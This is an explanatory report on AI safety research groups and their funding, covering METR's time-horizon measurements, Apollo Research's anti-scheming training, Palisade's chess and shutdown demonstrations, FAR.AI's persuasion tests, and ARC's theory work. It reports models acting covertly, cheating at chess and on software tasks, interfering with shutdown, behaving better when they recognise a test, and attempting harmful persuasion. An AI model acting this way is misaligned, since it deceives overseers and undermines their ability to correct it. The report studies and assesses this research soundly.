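METR published new results on November 20, 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish now doubles about every 3.6 months.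 If it had kept doubling every seven months for a year and a half from o3's 110 minutes, it would have reached only about 11 hours.

### How much the time horizon shows

Statisticians and other analysts have mostly found the growth more reliable than the individual estimates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Human times were missing or invalid for 29% of the tasks, and METR used an expert's figure instead. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth.

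METR's own checks also suggest a weakness in the curve. Failures on very easy tasks flatten it, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. Other reasonable curves would cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and could double their 80% horizons.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a November 2026 analysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, examined the uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with task length would not cancel out. ErnestScribbler gives the example of METR assigning stronger people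 to the harder tasks, but could not test for this without more data.

A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are unlike real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google had released about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted scores on a general index of AI capability into METR horizons, so some of the gap may come from the conversion.

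METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs. They are self-contained and a program can score them, and METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. METR also lists as a limit that most human work lasting months requires collaboration, which none of its tasks did. The dispute is therefore mainly about growth. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. Naam replies that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. His figures cover only four months at one company, but they come from the kind of work the forecasts are about.

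In one task in the November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Together with the week-long software tasks, this suggests that models are improving at both kinds of work but are much more capable when a program can check the answer.

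SFF's $204,000 could have paid for only a small part of METR's research. In October 2024, shortly before SFF announced its recommendations, METR secured $17 million through the Audacious Project, a programme that brings together large donors. SFF's contribution was about 1% of that amount.

### Apollo Research and training against covert behaviour

Apollo Research tests whether models deceive the people they work for. Its earlier studies found that several leading models sometimes did so in artificial situations where honesty conflicted with a goal the researchers had set.

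In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI published an attempt to train such behaviour away, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues. They focused on covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about a written set of principles before acting, including a rule against covert actions. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training examples, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

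A model may behave well because it recognises a test. The models' written reasoning often mentioned the possibility of a test, so the researchers raised and lowered the models' awareness of being tested and found that greater awareness led to fewer covert actions. Schoen and colleagues accept that awareness may explain part of the improvement. It need not explain all of the roughly thirtyfold drop, but these figures do not show how often the models acted covertly in ordinary use. OpenAI has since replaced both models, and the rates do not apply to their successors.

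The study needed OpenAI's cooperation because outsiders cannot retrain its models in this way. Apollo also had larger donors than SFF. Open Philanthropy gave it one general-support grant of $2,178,700, nearly nine times what SFF recommended for Apollo in 2024. SFF listed Rethink Priorities, a research charity, as the recipient of its grant on Apollo's behalf.

### Palisade Research and cheating at chess

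Palisade Research, which received the largest recommendation of the twelve technical groups, builds demonstrations of AI capabilities to inform decision makers. Mowshowitz thought too few groups did this. In his experience, people in national security respond best to concrete examples. He had high confidence in Palisade and thought it could use between $250,000 and $2 million from donors outside the SFF round.

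Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues published its best-known demonstration, *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, in February 2025. They told several models to beat Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, tried to cheat in 45 of 122 games (37%) and won seven of them that way. DeepSeek's R1, another reasoning model, also cheated without a hint, though less often. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models of an older kind, cheated only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

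Critics can fairly object that the setting invited cheating, since a model told to beat an opponent it cannot beat has no honest way to succeed. Bondarenko and colleagues reply that they used realistic instructions and avoided the heavier nudging of some earlier studies. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not cheat in the same situation, which gives that reply some support. The experiment still gives no reason to expect cheating in 37% of ordinary tasks. Palisade's later shutdown tests, in which some models interfered with attempts to switch them off, met a similar objection that the instructions were unclear.

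METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol is better evidence than Palisade's own answer that reasoning models cheat outside unwinnable chess games. METR designed its software tasks to measure ability, and people had completed most of them honestly, but this much newer model cheated often enough to make its score hard to interpret. METR cautions that the instructions in its testing software may also affect how often models cheat, so the rate remains uncertain even on these tasks.

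### FAR.AI and attempts at persuasion

FAR.AI's safety research includes tests of whether models will do harmful things when asked. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measured whether a model would try to persuade people, while most earlier tests of persuasion measured whether a model could change their minds.

In their test, one AI model plays the persuader and another plays the person to be persuaded, over several turns of conversation. The topics range from ordinary controversies and conspiracy theories to plainly harmful subjects such as incitement and radicalisation. A third model checks the conversation for attempts to persuade. Kowal and colleagues found that many models often tried to persuade on harmful topics, including models with public parameters and models available only through a company's service.

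Kowal and colleagues deliberately measure whether a model tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds. An attempt already shows that the model's safeguards failed to stop it, and researchers can count attempts without exposing anyone to extremist arguments. That is a good reason to test for willingness, but it leaves the amount of harm unknown, because a willing model may be unconvincing and tests with a simulated listener provide little evidence about the effect on a real one. The result also depends on the judge model, which has to tell an attempt at persuasion from a neutral account of someone's views.

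The findings describe models from mid-2025 and earlier, so they are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The method is easier to reuse, because other researchers can run the same conversations with any new model.

Open Philanthropy supported FAR.AI in January 2024 and later that year recommended a larger grant of $2.4 million for several alignment projects by independent researchers mentored by Ethan Perez. SFF's grant of $383,000 was about a sixth the size of the larger grant but, unlike that one, was unrestricted.

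### The Center for AI Safety and Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025 because leading models had nearly perfect scores on older tests of knowledge. According to *SCOPE* (2025), it has 2,500 questions from experts in fields that include mathematics, the sciences, history and the social sciences, and many require interpreting an image or diagram. *ReThinker* (2026) counts 2,158 questions that need only text. Mathematics makes up 45% of these. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest require a short answer that exactly matches the correct one.

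GPT-4 and Claude 3 scored below 10%, and Grok-4, released in July 2025, scored about 25% on the text questions. Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro that November, and later models have scored higher.

The starting scores were low partly because of how the centre chose the questions. Kwa and colleagues point out that the exam's makers filtered out questions that the best models of the time could answer. A score near zero at release therefore showed that the filter had worked, and it exaggerated how far those models were from expert knowledge in general. Later models were not used to filter the questions, so the rise in scores is more informative than the starting point.

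Some of the official answers may also be wrong. The research organisation FutureHouse concluded in July 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. The exam's makers responded with their own review, and *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reports an expert disagreement rate of about 18% for questions in biology, chemistry and health. Either figure limits a perfect candidate's score in those subjects, but the effect on the whole exam is smaller. Biology and medicine account for about 10% of the text questions, so an error rate of 30% there would lower a perfect candidate's overall score by about three percentage points.

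The exam measures something much narrower than METR's tasks do. A model that can answer hard questions with known solutions may still be unable to carry out a long project or choose a question worth asking. The exam also does not test whether a model behaves safely, so its value for safety is mainly that it gives researchers and governments a common measure of what models know.

Experts submitted most of the questions in the autumn of 2024, before SFF's main-round money could have reached the centre. That year, SFF's Initiative Committee gave the centre $1 million in general support and $300,000 for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that controls exports of advanced chips. The centre's separate advocacy organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, received a further $1 million from the committee and a recommendation of $1,621,000 in the main round.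 The two organisations' combined total for 2024 was about $5.1 million, nearly twice what the main round recommended for all twelve technical groups.

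## Theory and agent foundations: the Alignment Research Center, Sam Eisenstat, Topos, ACS, MIRI and Mila

An evaluation that tests a model on a million conversations will almost certainly miss a catastrophic behaviour that occurs once in a billion. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, wants to estimate how often such behaviour would occur by analysing the model's structure. The other theory groups work on different problems, including what makes something a concept and how people might lose influence over their own institutions.

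### Estimating rare failures without sampling

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the aim with a detector that flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds once in a million runs. If the structure of the model and the detector shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. It would take about 10¹⁸ runs of the model to see one catastrophe, but three million runs are enough to estimate the probability of each condition separately and multiply the results.

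Real networks won't divide so neatly. ARC expects a full explanation of a network to be about as large as the network and possibly just as unreadable, so it wants an algorithm, rather than a person, to use the explanation. Most interpretability research aims for partial explanations that people can understand.

Averaging 1/ε² random runs of a model gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of its output. ARC's working hypothesis, the matching sampling principle, is that every network design has an estimator that does at least as well in about the same computing time, given the network's parameters and an explanation of roughly the same length. Because an explanation could simply contain the answer, ARC also requires the estimator to handle randomly chosen variations of the question.

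The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not managed to define formally. Roughly, it must never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a model takes n-bit inputs, a first analysis suggests that its average output is 0, and a hundred test inputs all give 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, counting only the inputs it had checked, until someone supplied a reason for the pattern. This would be strange for an ordinary program, but it makes sense for a model that may recognise tests and behave well only during them.

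### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's approach assumes that explanations exist. It bases this belief on a principle from the mathematician Timothy Gowers: if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. ARC proposed a formal version in 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which are networks of logic gates that never turn two different inputs into the same output. Let C be such a circuit with 3n bits of input and 3n bits of output. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives C and a string of advice π, such that:

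- for every C that has property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

A counting argument shows why P would be an outrageous coincidence. An input ending in n zeros has 2n bits left to vary, so there are 2²ⁿ such inputs. If the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each of them has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that ends in n zeros. The chance that none does is roughly

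(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

With n = 10, about a million inputs each have a 1 in 1,024 chance of succeeding, so on average 1,024 of them would succeed. The chance that none does is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

Some circuits satisfy P anyway. For example, a circuit that flips every bit satisfies it for an obvious reason, because it turns n final zeros into n final ones. The conjecture implies that every circuit satisfying P has some feature that can be described in short advice that makes V accept, while nearly all random circuits have no feature that would make V accept.

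V may accept some circuits that don't satisfy P, as long as it rejects at least 99% of random circuits whatever the advice. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. ARC suspects that even its weaker version, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit satisfies P by chance.

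A trained network predicts far better than a random one, a surprising property that needs an explanation. The Alignment Research Center says a refutation might make it lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and change direction.

Later work has extended the conjecture but not settled it. De Bona proved in *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* (2025) that, given one further plausible assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies much stronger versions. Eric Neyman of ARC reports experiments in which small circuits with the property had a very obvious structure that explained it. The conjecture predicts this, but such explanations are easiest to see in small circuits.

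Dunbar and Aaronson extended the question to neural networks in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025). Using an approximation from physics-style theories of deep learning, they found that very wide random networks have nearly independent outputs exactly when their activation function, the function applied between layers, is nonlinear and averages zero on Gaussian inputs. They restated the conjecture for such networks and said they were agnostic about whether it is true. The networks may need to be exponentially wide before their outputs are as independent as the counting argument requires.

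### How well the estimates work so far

ARC has made more measurable progress on estimation itself. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied multilayer perceptrons (simple networks of fully connected layers) with random parameters. They tried to calculate each network's average output over Gaussian inputs without running it.

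For example, suppose a single unit multiplies two independent standard Gaussian inputs by 3 and 4, adds the results, and replaces any negative total with zero. The total before that last step is Gaussian with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. A standard formula then gives an average output of 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating this average by sampling would take about 9,500 random inputs to bring the typical error down to 0.03.

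Deeper layers are harder because their inputs are no longer Gaussian. Wu and colleagues describe the values in each layer by their cumulants. First-order cumulants are the averages, second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and higher orders measure departures from a Gaussian distribution. The algorithm starts with the input's known cumulants and approximates those of each layer in turn, up to a chosen order K. The last layer's averages are the answer. In a wide network, each unit adds up many small contributions, so its total is nearly Gaussian and a few orders are enough.

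Wu and colleagues proved that their best method reduces the computation sampling needs by a factor equal to the network's width, for a fixed number of layers and sufficiently small errors. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used the more common kind that sets negative values to zero. In networks with 256 units per layer, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for the same amount of arithmetic with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight layers, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling.

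The results on rare events matter most for safety. The researchers estimated the chance that an output passed a high threshold, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 random runs. With that much computation, random sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than 1 in 5,695. The new method's relative error stayed below 30% for events a hundred times rarer, or about 1 in 570,000.

These networks were untrained. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), Hilton compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, and expects the inductive step, following a network as it learns, to be much harder. ARC has used related methods on other random problems, including estimating the number of solutions to random logic formulas (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, 2026). According to Hilton's *AlgZoo*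 (2026), the largest trained network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and a serious attempt to understand one with 432 failed.

An open contest has since exposed the weakness on deep networks. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), the Alignment Research Center invited anyone to improve on its estimates for random networks and said it strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling. The first phase used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd, the contest's host, reported in *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) that the best entries tended to be variations on sampling.

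*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a contestant's survey of the published entries, found that the cumulant methods did badly. Tracking only averages and covariances gave about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. The gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32, where the method also became unstable. The survey doesn't cover how the leading contestants got their scores, because they published nothing.

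This doesn't contradict the proof, which holds for fixed depth as width grows. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on depth divided by width, which was 1/8 in the first phase. For the second phase, the organisers changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 units to give cumulant methods a better chance. This lowered the ratio to 1/64, the same as in the four-layer networks on which ARC's method had beaten sampling. But the method is still far from handling networks in general if the organisers have to choose a favourable shape for it.

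The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funded the work by Wu and colleagues. They do not mention SFF in their acknowledgements.

### Sam Eisenstat and condensation

Eisenstat, a mathematician who previously worked at MIRI, published *Condensation: a theory of concepts* in 2025. The theory concerns how to divide information about the world into parts, called latent variables, and when those parts count as concepts. In ordinary information theory, the aim is to store everything as compactly as possible. Abram Demski explains in *Condensation and relevance* (2026) that condensation also sorts the information, so that someone can answer a typical question by looking up only a small part of it.

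Suppose someone tosses three fair coins. Ann sees coins 1 and 2, and Bob sees coins 1 and 3. A clerk must file notes so that a reader can find out what Ann saw, what Bob saw, or both.

- With one file for Ann and one for Bob, each question takes two bits of reading, but both together take four because coin 1 appears twice.
- With a single file for all three coins, both questions together take three bits, but so does each question alone.
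- With a separate note for each coin, where coin 1's note is shared, either question takes two bits and both together take three.

The last system reaches the minimum for every question, and any other system that does so must put the same information in its shared note. That note must be one bit long, since 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. The notes for Ann's question total two bits, exactly as much as she saw, so they can't contain anything else. The same is true for Bob, so the shared note can contain only what both of them saw, which is coin 1.

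Eisenstat's objectivity theorem generalises this. *Elementary condensation* (2026) summarises it as the claim that any two agents who divide up the same data well enough will agree on its concepts. If AI models divided up their data that well, researchers might be able to find human concepts inside them. The theorem doesn't show that they do, because it assumes that both agents divide up the data well.

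The theory has a small following. Demski introduced it to a wider audience in a review, *Condensation* (2025), which compares it to John Wentworth's research on natural abstractions, the idea that different minds will settle on similar concepts. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) also lists posts by Gillen and Chiang and by Kirchner, and proposes further mathematical work. These works mostly explain or extend the theory, and none tests it on a large AI model.

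### Topos, ACS and MIRI

The Topos Institute develops category theory, the mathematics of how structures combine and translate into one another, and builds software based on it. People use its web tool, CatColab, to build formal models together, such as causal diagrams or database designs. In a causal diagram, an arrow is marked plus if more of one thing leads to more of another, and minus if it leads to less. The sign of a chain of arrows is the product of the individual signs. More deer lead to more wolves (+) and more wolves lead to fewer deer (−), so the loop is negative and tends to stabilise itself. Because the rules for combining arrows are explicit, software can search a large model for such loops.

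Topos's work is relevant to AI safety because of proposals to have an AI system prove that its plans are safe according to a model of the world that people can inspect. Topos researchers have worked on the mathematics of such models for Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The proof would cover only what the model includes, and writing an adequate model of something like a city or an economy may be harder than producing the proof. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $300,000 of its Initiative Committee's money for Topos as "CatColab development" and the other $100,000 as general support.

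The best-known work from ACS is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues. It is an argument about society and contains almost no mathematics.

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. As AI becomes cheaper and better at these roles, institutions that replace people will outcompete those that don't, and people will lose the influence that came from being needed.
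3. Losses in one area make those in another harder to reverse. Companies that no longer need workers can lobby governments that no longer need taxpayers, for example, until people can't regain control.

None of this requires an AI system to rebel. An obvious objection is that people with capable and loyal AI advisers would notice the trend and use them to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that any company or country that held back would still lose out to competitors, and that people would be losing control of the institutions they need to coordinate. This answer is persuasive for individual companies but weaker for governments, which have sometimes restrained competition when the danger was clear. The paper doesn't estimate how likely governments are to do so here.

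For years, MIRI was the main organization doing agent foundations research. By the 2024 round, it had dissolved its agent foundations team and turned mainly to policy and public communication. Its most prominent later work was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The $54,000 SFF recommended for MIRI is therefore poor evidence that SFF supported theory. Without it, the theory total falls from $631,000 to $577,000.

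### Mila and Safe AI for Humanity

The Initiative Committee's $4 million for Mila was general support for Safe AI for Humanity, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund allowed some of it to go to overheads. The Fund does not describe the work further.

The public description of Mila's grant is too vague to credit the grant with any particular result. A connection to the work of Yoshua Bengio, Mila's founder, is plausible. In February 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals, and could be used to block risky actions by other AI systems. In June 2025 he launched a non-profit, LawZero, to build it, and press reports named Tallinn among its first donors. However, SFF's entry mentions neither Scientist AI nor LawZero, and Tallinn's donation to LawZero doesn't show how Mila spent the earlier money.

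### Whether such work is worth funding

Mowshowitz still valued agent foundations after the 2024 round. He argues that donors who understand an obscure cause should be especially ready to support it, because others will probably fund the opportunities that anyone can recognise as good. That argument applies to condensation, which is very obscure, and one salary makes a large difference in a field with so few researchers.

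The possible benefit is also large. ARC hopes to watch a network's training, record the structure it acquires, and use that record to estimate the chance of catastrophic behaviour. Developers could then train the network to reduce that chance without first seeing a catastrophe. ARC thinks building the record might take about as much computing as the training itself. That would double the computing needed, which would be a small expense for protection against a model that deceives its testers.

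The case against funding this work is that it may produce results too late, or never. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher writes that when it comes to finding structure and using it in an estimate, ARC does not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning. He can't explain how one optional part of the plan, detecting when a model does well for the wrong reasons, would work, and he doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Meanwhile, the length of software tasks that AI can finish has been doubling within months. A donor who expects dangerous systems in a few years has good reason to prefer work on models that already exist.

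AI may also speed up the theory. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) encouraged contestants to use language models, partly because it now sees ways to make progress on some of its core problems by improving a measurable score. Henry (2026) reports in his entry, *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, that Claude proposed experiments, wrote the code and drafted the paper while he directed the research and reviewed the results. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, his correction improved on its starting point about 8.4-fold. ARC is unsure whether entries written mostly by AI will teach it anything general. Improving a score is also easier to hand over to AI than the problems that hold ARC back most, such as defining "mechanistic" or working out what an explanation of a trained network should look like.
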